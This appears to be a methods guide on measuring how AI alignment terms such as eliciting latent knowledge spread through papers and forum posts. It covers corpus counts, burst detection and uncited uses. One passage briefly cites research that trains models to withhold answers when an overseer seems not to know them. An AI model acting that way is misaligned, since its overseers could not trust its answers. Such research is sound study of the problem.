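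Roytburg and Miller's corpus contains a false decline, as did the first version of Kirchner and colleagues' data. They found 510 relevant papers from 2020, 1,871 from 2024 and only 1,275 from 2025, but they had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML because the databases had not yet added them. In Silva and Oduro's corpus, which does include them, these two conferences supplied 43 percent of all papers for 2025. An incomplete last year is a common problem, and the simplest solution is to leave that year out or to compare it with earlier years using only the conferences present in both.

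Silva and Oduro used a language model to read every abstract instead of searching for keywords. Their corpus contains 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences, also from 2020 to 2025. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when the class was unclear, since a later stage could remove a paper but not recover one. This left 3,172 candidates for safety. In the second stage, a version of the same model used a longer prompt to judge how central safety was to each paper, and confirmed 2,182 of them.

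They tested these labels by running the same prompts on samples of 400 and 454 papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different family.

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: keep the paper or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Second stage: confirm the paper | 85% | 0.46 |
| Second stage: which group of subtopics it belongs to | 85% | 0.83 |

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the middle row is the weakest. Most candidates pass the second stage, so much of the agreement there could be due to chance. The researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, at 0.79. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 72 percent under kappa and about 29 percent under AC1. Probably the count of 2,182 is roughly right, but many individual papers could be judged either way.

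One of the two researchers judged the 131 cases where the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label in 96, or 73 percent. The researcher agreed in 29 of 34 cases for confirming papers, but in only 12 of 30 for the first stage. All 18 first-stage errors were papers the model kept but should have dropped, which fits the instruction to keep doubtful ones. This check cannot reveal papers that both models got wrong, and because only one person judged the cases, it doesn't measure how far people would agree.

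The definition of safety creates more uncertainty than any of these. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of their papers to ones that Roytburg and Miller had classified. Silva and Oduro's first stage put 81 percent of the earlier study's 2,091 ethics papers under ethics, but only 27 percent of its 1,882 safety papers under safety. Most of the other safety papers went to reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness as safety, while Silva and Oduro wanted only work on highly capable systems. Neither definition is wrong, but the share of safety papers that mention reward hacking could differ greatly between them.

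### Choosing what to divide by

A raw count rises when the literature grows, even if interest in the term stays the same. *Normalised frequency* corrects for this:

normalised frequency = texts using the term in a period / texts in the corpus in the same period

Correcting for the growth of the corpus can make a large difference. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, about 38 times as many. Over the same years, their corpus grew from 6,946 papers to 20,160, so safety's share rose from 0.5 percent to 6.4 percent, a 13-fold increase.

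A share calculated from the wrong total can be as misleading as a raw count. Agent foundations is a theoretical branch of alignment that studies how an ideal agent would reason and choose. According to Silva and Oduro, it "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. But those shares work out to about 6 papers in 2020 (0.176 × 34) and about 8 in 2025 (0.006 × 1,282). These counts are estimates from rounded percentages, since the paper publishes only the six-year total of 37.

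| Measure of agent foundations | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers (estimated) | 6 | 8 | Up by a third |
| Papers per 10,000 in the whole corpus | 8.6 | 4.0 | Down by just over half |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% | Down by 97% |

The number of papers stayed about the same while the rest of safety research grew enormously. The first row shows whether people stopped doing this work, and the last row shows its place within the safety field. The 2020 share is also fragile because there were only 34 safety papers that year, so moving one in or out of the category changes the share by about 3 percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark the years with fewer than 50 safety papers on their chart and warn that the shares in those years are unstable.

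The total number of papers in the corpus is the best main denominator for tracing a newly coined term, because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of safety. The share of safety papers that use the term is a useful second figure if the analyst states the definition and gives the counts beside it.

A term's count can also be divided by the total number of words. *Anatomy of scientific evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2014) traced scientific words through two centuries of digitized books by dividing each word's occurrences in a year by all the words in that year's books. The analysis starts in 1800, and every year from then on has at least 70 million words. This works well for a collection of that size, but in a small corpus one paper can dominate the result. For example, a corpus might have 1,000 papers of 8,000 words each, in which 20 papers use a phrase twice and one uses it 60 times.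 The phrase then occurs 100 times in 8 million words, or 12.5 times per million. Without that one paper, the rate drops to about 5 per million, but the share of papers using the phrase only drops from 2.1 to 2.0 percent.

### Fitting a diffusion curve

With a series of yearly frequencies, an analyst may want to know whether a term is still spreading or has levelled off. Losee (1995), in *The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines*, treated a term as something that spreads from people who use it to people who don't yet. The rate of growth is then

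R = (c / pₘ) × pₜ × (pₘ − pₜ)

Here pₘ is the number of potential users, pₜ is the number who have used the term by time t, and c is a constant that sets the speed.

With 100 potential users and a c of 0.6 per year, a term that 10 people have used gains (0.6/100) × 10 × 90 = 5.4 new users a year. At 50 users it gains 15 a year, and at 90 it gains 5.4 again. Growth is slow at first because few people know the term and can pass it on, and slow at the end because few are left to learn it. Adding each year's gain to the total gives roughly 10, 15, 23, 34, 47, 62, 76 and 87 users, which makes an S-shaped curve.

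To compare terms with this pattern, Losee calculated the share of documents in the database whose title or abstract contained a term in each two-year period, then plotted how fast that share was rising or falling. For example, psychologists in the 1970s wrote about "minimal brain dysfunction", which was renamed "attention deficit disorder" (ADD) in the 1980s and then "attention deficit hyperactivity disorder" (ADHD). Growth in the use of "ADD" peaked around 1984, and growth in the use of "ADHD" reached a higher peak around 1990.

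Losee suggests that use of the term ADHD may have grown faster because psychologists found the concept more important or useful. A simpler explanation is that thousands of people already studied the condition and switched to the new name when the profession's diagnostic manual adopted it. The same could easily happen with an alignment term that a well-known laboratory adopts, so a steep curve for one name may only show how quickly people switched to it.

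Losee used the same curves to look for terms moving between disciplines. Growth in the term "chaos" peaked in mathematics around 1980 and in education about ten years later. A similar lag between forum posts and conference papers wouldn't prove that one group learned the term from the other. Losee says that establishing a causal link would require analyzing citations.

The equation treats the number of potential users as fixed, although alignment research has grown many times over. It also describes the number of people who have ever used a term, which can never fall, whereas the number of papers per year can. Fitting it to yearly paper counts is therefore only an approximation, and the cumulative number of distinct authors who have used the term is a closer match.

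The greater difficulty is that the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where it will end. Solving the equation gives

pₜ = pₘ / (1 + ((pₘ − p₀) / p₀) × e^(−ct))

where p₀ is the number of users at the start. Compare two terms that both start with 2 users and have a c of 0.6, one with 100 potential users and the other with 1,000.

| Years since the start | Users if 100 are possible | Users if 1,000 are possible |
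|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 8 | 71 | 196 |

After three years the terms differ by one user, and chance could easily change either count by three. No fitting method can recover the ceiling from data like these. An analyst should wait until growth has clearly begun to slow before estimating a ceiling, and should then check whether the slowdown comes from an incomplete final year. Losee also left out any point based on fewer than eight documents in four years. Eight is a sensible minimum for drawing a line, but far too few for estimating pₘ.

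### Detecting a burst

A more modest question is whether papers using the term appeared unusually fast during some period. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduced a method for finding such periods from the gaps between successive texts.

1. List the gaps in time between one paper and the next. If there are n gaps over a total time T, the average gap is T/n.
2. Suppose that papers arrive at one of several rates. The base rate is n/T, and each higher level multiplies the rate by a number s, often 2.
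3. Give each gap a cost at each level. At a rate α, a gap of length x costs αx − ln α. This comes from the exponential distribution, the usual model for events that occur at random at a steady rate. Short gaps are cheaper at high rates and long gaps are cheaper at low ones.
4. Charge γ ln n for every step up to a higher level, and nothing for stepping down. The number γ, normally 1, controls how reluctant the method is to declare a burst.
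5. Find the sequence of levels with the lowest total cost. A burst is any stretch above the base level.

Suppose a term appears in 11 papers over 40 months, with 10 gaps averaging 4 months. If x is a gap's length divided by that average, its penalty is x at the base level and 2x − 0.69 at the next level up, so the higher level reduces the penalty by 0.69 − x. If six consecutive papers come out half a month apart, each of the five gaps between them is 0.125 of the average and reduces the penalty by about 0.57, for a total of 2.84. This exceeds the penalty for moving up a level, which is ln 10, or 2.30, so the method detects a burst. If those papers were a month apart, the total reduction would be about 2.2, and there would be no burst.

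Anyone using existing software should check how it reports the result. Binder's *kleinberg {bursts}* documents a version for the programming language R. This version dates a burst from the paper before the first short gap, the first of the six in this example. The first row of its output always covers the period from the first paper to the last, so a single row means there was no burst.

Each gap can save at most ln s per level, so a burst needs more than γ ln n / ln s short gaps. With s = 2 and γ = 1, a term with 10 gaps needs at least four short ones, even if the papers are almost simultaneous. A term with five papers can have a burst only if four of them appear at almost the same time. The absence of a burst therefore means very little for a rare term.

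Kleinberg's method requires every gap between publication dates to be greater than zero, but a conference may publish thousands of papers on the same day. Preprints have exact dates, but they cluster around conference deadlines, so the method may detect the deadlines. A growing field also shortens the gaps for every term.

Kleinberg's version for texts that arrive in batches avoids these problems by comparing shares. The base level is the term's share of all papers over the whole period, p, and the burst level is s times that. For a year in which r out of d papers use the term, the burst level saves

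r ln s + (d − r) × ln((1 − sp) / (1 − p))

The charge for stepping up is still γ ln n, where n is now the number of years.

Whether agent foundations had a burst in 2020 depends on the denominator. The field had an estimated 37 papers over six years, about 6 of them in 2020. For 2020 alone to count as a burst, treating it as one must improve the fit by more than the penalty of ln 6, or 1.79. The improvement is 0.45 if the denominator is all 69,290 papers, but 3.67 if it is the 2,182 safety papers. With the smaller denominator, the burst would disappear if three of the six papers belonged to another category.

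The counts are too small for burst detection when the result depends heavily on the denominator and on a few labels. The analyst can test this by rerunning the method with a few papers added or removed. If the result changes, the analyst can publish a dated list of the papers instead of the curve, since six or eight papers don't take long to read.

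## Including forum posts and other informal publications

Many alignment terms first appeared in documents that scholarly indexes cover poorly or not at all. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), for example, began as a shared Google document. An analyst who searches only papers will usually date such terms too late and may credit them to the wrong people.

### How the ELK report came out

The report by Christiano and colleagues is dated December 2021 on its first page. They worked on it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which announced it on its own website with a link to the Google document. In the announcement, ARC invited questions throughout that December on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, a larger discussion site that carries many of the same posts. The LessWrong entry, by paulfchristiano, Xu and Cotra (2021), appeared on 14 December. It contains only a link to the document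 and has an estimated reading time of one minute.

The same report therefore has at least four public pages that don't match. ARC's announcement calls it a report, but the report's opening sentence calls it a "post". The document lists Cotra second and Xu third, while the LessWrong entry reverses them and gives Christiano's username instead of his name. A program that downloads forum posts will collect the one-minute entry and miss the report. The corpus would then include the most important text about ELK only as a few lines that barely use the term.

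### Which papers took up the name

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, without using labelled answers. They credit Christiano and colleagues with posing the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their view, Christiano and colleagues' report treats ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem, whereas they treat theirs as an empirical problem that researchers can work on with current models.

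A year later, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used the term in a title, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the correct answers from the models' internal activity. Their best method closed 89 percent of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. They too credit Christiano and colleagues with introducing ELK.

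*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) cites the ELK report by Christiano and colleagues, as does *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) in its discussion of ELK. Two more recent preprints, *Rift* (2026) and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), also trace the problem to Christiano and colleagues. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) instead cites Burns and colleagues when describing the aim of the field.

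| Preprint | Date | Source given for ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | December 2022 | Christiano and colleagues, dated 2022 |
| Mallen and colleagues | December 2023 | Christiano and colleagues, dated 2021 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | December 2023 | Christiano and colleagues, in the reference list |
| *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* | April 2024 | Christiano and colleagues, dated 2021 |
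| Chereddy | March 2026 | Burns and colleagues |
| *MechELK* | May 2026 | Mallen and colleagues |
| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | June 2026 | Christiano and colleagues, dated 2021 |
| *Rift* | June 2026 | Christiano and colleagues |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | August 2026 | Christiano and colleagues, dated 2021 |

Seven of the nine point to the right document. The nine are not a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about the literature as a whole. The name is still in use. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a testbed for ELK methods, consisting of models they trained to withhold an answer when the overseer seems not to know it.

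### What goes wrong in the trace

A full-text search of these preprints alone would date ELK to December 2022, a year late, and a title search would date it to December 2023, two years late. An earlier preprint may mention the phrase in passing, which would shorten the first delay. Dates can also be late when authors do eventually submit their work to a preprint server. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI reached arXiv more than a year after he first published it, so a corpus of preprints would date any concept it introduced more than a year late.

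A second problem is that the founding document may have no record in an index. Indexes get most of their records from publishers and preprint servers, which supply a title, authors, a date and a permanent identifier. Nobody supplies these for a report shared as a Google document. When an index processes a paper that cites the report, it may drop the reference because it has no record to match it to. The report can therefore appear to have no citations even if it has influenced dozens of papers.

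Other indexes create a record from the reference itself, but this works badly if authors write the reference in different ways. Burns and colleagues cite the technical report "Eliciting latent knowledge" with the year 2022 and a URL that ends in "edit". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites it with the subtitle "How to tell if your eyes deceive you" and the year 2021, and omits "edit" from the URL. A program that compares titles, years or whole URLs will treat these as two documents and split the citations between them.

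Even a preprint with a permanent identifier can be cited inconsistently. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* credits the "quirky" models paper to Mallen and Belrose, although the current version has four authors. The preprint number makes it easy to see that this is the same paper, but the ELK report has no such number.

The last error is giving the credit to a later paper, as *MechELK* does with Mallen and colleagues' paper. *MechELK* also credits them with CCS, a method for finding hidden beliefs, although they attribute that method to Burns and colleagues. Its reference list contains neither the ELK report nor Burns and colleagues' paper. Its authors may plausibly have looked for a formal paper with the problem's name in the title, in which case the missing record caused the missing credit, but carelessness would explain the omission equally well.

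Crediting a later paper can also change what the name appears to mean. Christiano and colleagues posed ELK as a problem about training. Mallen and colleagues describe it as the search for patterns in a network's internal activity that track the truth, which is one possible route to a solution. Chereddy gives nearly the same description but cites Burns and colleagues for it. An analyst who treated one of these later papers as the founding document would define ELK too narrowly and might exclude work on it that doesn't examine a model's internal activity.

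### What Google Scholar covers

Google Scholar is the index most likely to contain informal publications, because it finds documents by searching the web. It also creates entries for works it has found only in other documents' reference lists. Its coverage of forums is patchy, however. One member of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a related discussion site, found only about 48 of the forum's pages in Google Scholar, a tiny fraction of the total, and members noticed that some entries had the wrong titles. That count has no firm date and is probably several years old.

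Part of the explanation may be technical. Google Scholar can read a web page's title, author and date from hidden tags. The owner of one personal website added such tags and his essays eventually appeared, though he wasn't sure which tags had made the difference. EA Forum developers also discussed adding them. The ELK report is a Google document, which has no such tags, so any Google Scholar entry for it probably comes from other papers' references and may exist in several versions.

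Google doesn't publish a list of what Google Scholar contains, and its coverage can change without notice. The analyst therefore has to check coverage directly, by running a search restricted to each forum's address and another for each known form of the document's title. The analyst should report the search date with any count.

### Repairing the record

The first step is to collect the posts. Kirchner and colleagues' collection is a useful start, but it ends in 2022. For each post, the analyst needs the full text, the publication date, and as much of the edit history as the site makes available, because authors often revise posts and someone may add a popular new term to an old post years later. As with preprints, the analyst dates a name by the first version that contains it. Shared documents are harder to date, since readers usually can't see earlier versions. Web archives can help, because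 an archived copy from January 2022 that contains a phrase proves that the phrase was there by then.

When a post is only a link, the analyst should download the linked document and store it with the post. ELK would then be recorded as one work with four addresses, a date of December 2021 and the report's full text.

Next, the analyst has to link each post to any paper that developed from it. Titles often change, so it is better to compare authors and passages of text, and to check whether one links to the other. A post that makes the same argument as the paper in looser language should count as a version of the paper, but a post with its own content should count as a separate work. For example, Burns wrote a separate forum post on how his team's paper fits into a broader plan for alignment, and Farquhar and colleagues cite both the post and the paper.

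The analyst then searches the full text of the papers for references missing from the indexes. The search should include footnotes, where authors often put web addresses. It should cover addresses from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum, Google Docs and any mirror sites. It should also cover titles, since some authors give no address. Farquhar and colleagues' entry for the ELK report, for instance, has the full title and the month, which is enough to identify the report.

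The best way to merge duplicates is to compare the identifier inside each address and ignore the rest. The Google document's 44-character identifier is the same in Burns and colleagues' reference and in the one in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum pages share a 17-character identifier. Software that extracts text from PDFs may insert a space or a backslash into these identifiers, so the program should remove those characters before comparing. References without an address need a looser match, such as the same authors in any order, the same opening words in the title, and years no more than one apart.

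Suppose 100 papers cite a report like this one. An index drops the reference in 20 of them and splits the rest across three records, with 45, 27 and 14 citations. The usual figure, taken from the top search result, would be 45, which misses more than half of the citing papers. Adding the three records gives 86, but this counts six papers twice because they cite both the document and the forum entry. Counting each paper once gives 80, and searching the reference lists for the report's web addresses recovers the other 20.

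Forum posts and papers should at first remain in separate series. Their totals grow at different rates, which can distort a combined share. In this invented case, a term is equally common in each source in both years:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts using the term | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Papers using the term | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) |
| Both together | 50 of 3,000 (1.7%) | 80 of 9,000 (0.9%) |

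The combined share falls by almost half only because papers make up more of the total in 2025. Separate series also show how long a term took to move from one group of writers to the other, which a combined series hides.

A combined count of posts and papers is still useful for measuring how many distinct works discuss an idea. Like a preprint and its conference version, a post and the paper rewritten from it then count as one work, which takes the date of the post.

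### Measuring attention on a forum

Some forum statistics resemble citation counts. Members can tag posts by topic, vote on them, and link from one post to another. LessWrong calls the vote total "karma". An undated copy of the ELK entry shows 230 karma, 95 karma on the Alignment Forum, and 90 comments.

The karma score of 230 gives more weight to votes from established members, so it doesn't show how many people voted. The Alignment Forum figure comes from a smaller group of members. Because the entry is a link, some voters may have responded to the announcement without opening the long document it links to. Karma also tends to rise with the number of active members, so it is fairer to compare a 2021 post with others from the same month than with one from 2015.

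Links between posts are closer to citations. LessWrong automatically lists the posts and comments that link to a given post, and calls these links *pingbacks*. A 2022 post that urged alignment researchers to put more of their work on arXiv has five on one copy of its page. Two come from the same weekly newsletter, which its writer published on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, and a third comes from a comment. The raw count of five therefore includes only two separate posts that took up the subject, one about the role of academia in AI safety and one about how to cite forum posts.

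Pingbacks could undercount links to the ELK report, because a writer who links straight to the Google document creates no pingback to the LessWrong entry. The analyst should also search all forum posts for the document's identifier, then count each linking post once. Tags need a similar check, because members add them by hand, miss some relevant posts, and sometimes create a tag long after the discussion began.

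Karma and pingback counts measure attention within one community. Only registered members can vote, and pingbacks come from the same small group of sites. An academic who reads a report on the forum, builds on it and cites it in a conference paper adds nothing to its karma. A post can also have hundreds of points without influencing anyone outside the forum. High karma with few citations could mean that an idea never left the community or that the indexes are missing citations, so it is worth finishing repairing the citation data before drawing any conclusion.

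### Should the posts move to arXiv?

Many of these problems would disappear if authors also published their best posts as preprints. The 2022 post made this case, and its readers debated it at length. Its author expected that preprints would be easier to find through Google Scholar, would reach people outside the alignment community, and would gather visible citations that attract more readers. A preprint would also make it clearer who had an idea first. The post's author gave the ELK report as one example of work that might belong on arXiv, but admitted to not having read it.

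One reader, a research consultant for industry and government, had searched the literature for decision-makers and almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't list. Another had helped turn a post on Goodhart's law into a paper, and reported 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since. This shows that a former post can do well on arXiv, but nobody knows how many citations it would have received as a post. Two posts he converted more recently had no citations that Google had indexed.

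Estimates of the work vary widely. The original post suggested that a submission could take less than an hour if everything went well. For the Goodhart paper, the contributor estimated about 100 hours of extra work by several people. The best figure is for a paper on why people work on agent foundations. One of its authors logged 89 hours on the conversion, after spending an estimated 20 hours or less writing the post it was based on. His co-author spent perhaps another 20 to 60 hours on the conversion, for a total of roughly 110 to 150. Much of this time went into extra writing, figures and citations that the co-author considered real improvements, but some went into margins and diagrams.

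ArXiv can also reject a submission. Its moderators turned down a study of how small neural networks learn, calling it a "blog post", a type of content they would not accept. They rejected it again after the author had it properly typeset, though other readers thought the research was clearly good enough. They also rejected a PDF of a long series of posts on brain-like AI, so its author put it in a different archive. A researcher with arXiv experience warned against flooding it and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that work that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go there.

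Other objections concern the benefits. One forum member estimated that a careful post gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort, and said that little of the forums' work fits an existing scientific field. Some people preferred not to publicise certain reports for fear of speeding up AI development. One reader found the ELK report rambling and wondered whether something much better would replace it within two years, but preprints were still citing it in the summer of 2026.

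Forum posts that become preprints aren't typical of what the forums produce, so a corpus of papers gives a skewed sample of informal work. These posts tend to look like conventional research already and to come from authors with time to spare. Comparing their citations with those of other posts can't by itself show how much arXiv increases citations, because authors are more likely to convert their better posts. Posts that arXiv rejected would make a fairer comparison group, since their authors also thought them worth submitting. However, few such cases are known, and the moderators may have had good reasons for some of the rejections.

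## Counting citations and finding uncited uses

Counting how often a term appears shows when it spread, but not where each author got it. Citations to the founding document are better evidence of the source, but authors often cite documents that barely influenced them, and they often use an idea without citing anyone.

### From a founding document to its citing passages

The analyst first decides which documents count as founding ones. ELK has one obvious candidate, the report by Christiano and colleagues. Goal misgeneralization has two, the 2022 papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. Citing either one acknowledges a source for the term, so a paper that cites one or both counts once. Reward hacking is harder because Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper also covers other problems, such as how an agent can explore safely, and many of its citations have nothing to do with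 reward hacking. For a document like that, it is better to count only citations that appear near the term or another name on the list.

The analyst then merges all versions of each founding document, including any web addresses that indexes treat as separate works, and extracts the citation contexts. The citing sentence and its neighbors usually make clear what a citation is for. Most citations play one of five roles. The examples in this table concern an invented problem, "approval drift", supposedly named in a forum post.

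| Role | What the citing paper does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | Names the problem and moves on | "Known risks include approval drift." |
| Definition | Adopts the document's wording or conditions | "We define approval drift as the original post does." |
| Method | Reuses a test, dataset or formula | "We apply the post's two-group test to a new model." |
| Problem addressed | Tries to measure, explain or reduce the problem | "Our training method reduces approval drift." |
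| Criticism | Disputes the concept or a claim about it | "Approval drift is only overfitting." |

A paper may cite the post several times for different reasons. Researchers can code every passage and then file the paper under the most substantial role the post plays in it. A paper that mentions approval drift in its introduction and later tests a remedy would count under "problem addressed". As with search results, two people should code the same sample and calculate Cohen's kappa.

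Suppose 210 papers cite the post: 126 as background, 24 for the definition, 12 for the method, 42 to address the problem and 6 to criticize it. A second founding document has only 70 citations, but 49 of them come from papers that address its problem. The first document looks three times as influential by total citations, although more papers address the second document's problem. The role of each citation therefore matters when judging whether a name led to new work, and hand-coded citations of the mesa-optimization paper are useful for that question.

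This mixture is expected, given research on why people cite. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018) describe two main theories in *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*. Under the sociologist Robert Merton's normative theory, authors cite work to give credit for its influence on them. Social-constructivist theory treats citations as tools of persuasion, so an author may cite a well-known researcher mainly to impress readers. Some authors also cite people they expect to review their paper.

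Both theories have evidence behind them, but many citations don't seem to fit the normative one. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, report that earlier studies classed up to half of citations as perfunctory, meaning they added nothing of substance to the citing paper, and up to 40 percent as persuasive. They also describe a survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, who asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations. The authors said that 54 percent had little or no influence on them. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

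Software can do some of the work of classifying citations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, had a language model label citations in 1,746 language-processing papers as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Its labels agreed moderately with the majority view of three human annotators (kappa of 0.60). The human authors' citations were 21 percent supporting, 19 percent contrasting and 60 percent mentioning.

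These three labels are too coarse for tracing a coined term, because none of them identifies papers that work on the problem. "Contrasting" also includes any baseline that a paper improves on, so the 19 percent figure does not measure criticism alone. A study of physics papers, discussed below, measured only the tone of sentences and found that about 3 percent of the sentences mentioning one famous idea were negative. An analyst looking for criticism would have to read the passages.

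### Papers that use the term without citing its source

When an idea becomes common knowledge, people stop citing its source. Few papers on general relativity, for example, cite Einstein's 1915 article. Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation* in 1968 and considered it the highest form of acknowledgement. A *hidden citation* is a clear use of a concept in a text that doesn't cite the concept's founding document.

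Suppose a search for "approval drift" finds the following papers.

| | Cites the founding document | Does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the term | 120 | 80 |
| Does not use the term | 90 | Outside the search |

Together, these groups contain 120 + 80 + 90 = 290 papers. A citation count finds 210 and misses the 80 that only use the term, while a term count finds 200 and misses the 90 that only cite the document. The chance that a paper cites the document, given that it mentions the term, is

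p(cite | mention) = 120 / (120 + 80) = 0.6

Only some of the 290 papers are evidence that the idea spread. Some of the 90 may discuss the idea under another name, but others may cite the post for an unrelated remark. Some of the 80 may use the phrase in another sense, as the economists did with "rater capture", so these would not be hidden citations. The analyst should read a sample from each group before using the total.

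Leaving the reference lists in the searched text would distort this calculation too. If the post's title contains "approval drift", all 90 citing papers that never use the term will appear to mention it. The result would be 210/290, or 0.72, making the term seem better credited than it is. This could happen with the ELK report, but not with Hubinger and colleagues' paper, because "mesa-optimization" isn't in its title.

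The information scientist Katherine McCain has measured uncited use for several well-known ideas. In *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2011) collected almost 5,300 database records from 1950 to 2008 for publications that cited one of two papers by John Nash or used the phrase "Nash equilibrium". In the last decade of that period, 60 to 70 percent of the publications collected for each year used the phrase without citing Nash.

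She later turned to full text. For *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database* (McCain 2014), she retrieved 3,707 JSTOR articles containing "bounded rationality" or "boundedly rational", phrases associated with the economist Herbert Simon. In a 10 percent sample, over 90 percent of the articles did not have the phrase in their database records, so an ordinary search would have missed them. The conference version of the study reports that uncited uses were significantly more common in these articles than in those with the phrase in their records. A search of titles and abstracts therefore underestimates the share of uses that are uncited.

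On average, 33 percent of the sampled articles that used the phrase in their main text gave no citation for it. The annual figures ranged from 0 to 70 percent with no clear trend, but the sample averaged only about 20 articles a year, so chance could explain much of that variation.

The rate also depends on what counts as giving credit. *Mining full‐text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation* (McCain, 2015) studied Simon's ideas in three disciplines using two measures. The strict measure counted every article with no reference to Simon beside the phrase, and the lenient one counted only articles with no reference there at all. For "bounded rationality" in economics, the strict rate was 82 percent and the lenient rate 43 percent, so roughly 39 percent of the articles credited somebody else. Reference lists can also matter, since 62 percent of the psychology articles the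 study retrieved for "bounded rationality" contained the phrase only in the title of a cited work.

An earlier study, McCain's *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012), found the same kind of gap for the "evolutionarily stable strategy", a concept from the biologist John Maynard Smith. The share of records that used the phrase without citing his work peaked at 62 percent. The rates were lower when McCain also counted citations to other authors beside the phrase.

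For approval drift, suppose 50 of the 80 non-citing papers cite a later paper beside the term and 30 cite nothing. The strict rate is then 80/200, or 40 percent, and the lenient rate is 30/200, or 15 percent. Both are worth publishing because a large gap between them means that a later paper is getting credit for coining the term, as Burns and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues sometimes do for ELK.

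### Finding catchphrases automatically

McCain chose each phrase and its source by hand. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) found both automatically with *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), a statistical method for finding topics across many documents. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of phrases with different probabilities. Unusually, the "document" for each paper was the passages in which other papers cited it, rather than its own text.

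1. They took the 9,999 papers that physics preprints in unarXive cited most. From each citing passage they kept up to three phrases just before the citation, after expanding abbreviations and removing common words. They also dropped single words and phrases outside a list of 100,000 distinctive ones. This left about 3.6 million pairs, each linking a phrase to the paper that the passage cited.
2. LDA assigned every pair to one of 2,000 topics.
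3. A phrase became a *catchphrase* if more than 95 percent of its occurrences belonged to one topic. "Quantum discord", for example, occurred 1,919 times, and 1,916 of these were in the same topic, a share of 0.998.
4. A paper became a *foundational paper* if it accounted for more than 5 percent of a topic's pairs. A 2001 paper accounted for 2,091 of the 9,742 pairs in the quantum discord topic, or 0.215. Meng and colleagues excluded books and reviews.
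5. They searched the full text of all 708,484 physics preprints for each catchphrase. A paper that contained one but cited none of the topic's foundational papers counted as a hidden citation.

The two thresholds are far apart because both are set to avoid false hidden citations. The threshold of 0.95 excludes general phrases such as "quantum mechanics", which people use without a particular paper in mind. The threshold of 0.05 admits several foundational papers per topic, and citing any of them counts as credit.

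To validate the method, Meng and colleagues asked two specialists, one in high-energy physics and one in quantum physics, to name the most fundamental paper for ten randomly chosen topics each. The algorithm had identified the specialist's choice in 18 of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. The check also covers only the link between phrases and papers, since the specialists did not judge whether the papers that lacked a citation should have included one.

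### How common hidden citations are

Meng and colleagues found 343 physics topics with hidden citations, though their supplement gives the number as 353. In four example topics, hidden citations made up between 35 and 66 percent of the credit they could detect. On average, individual foundational papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one.

They rightly call that last figure provisional. Their method counts hidden citations by topic, so they have to divide the credit when a topic has two foundational papers. They split the 13,447 hidden citations of one string theory topic roughly 69 to 31 between two papers, in proportion to how strongly each represented the topic. The ratio of hidden to explicit citations also varies widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every explicit one, whereas their fitted curve suggests that a topic with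 5,000 explicit citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones, so multiplying an alignment paper's citations by 1.98 would not give a sensible estimate of its influence.

Meng and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.611) between the number of times a topic was mentioned and the chance that a paper mentioning it would cite a foundational paper. The number of citations a topic had was almost unrelated to that chance (a correlation of 0.016). They conclude that the more scientists discuss a discovery, the less they feel the need to cite it.

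This explanation is plausible, but some of the correlation may come from how p(cite | mention) is calculated. The number of mentions is the denominator, so any error that adds mentions lowers the estimate. For example, a slightly too general catchphrase would match many papers that have no reason to cite the foundational paper. The threshold of 0.95 limits this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

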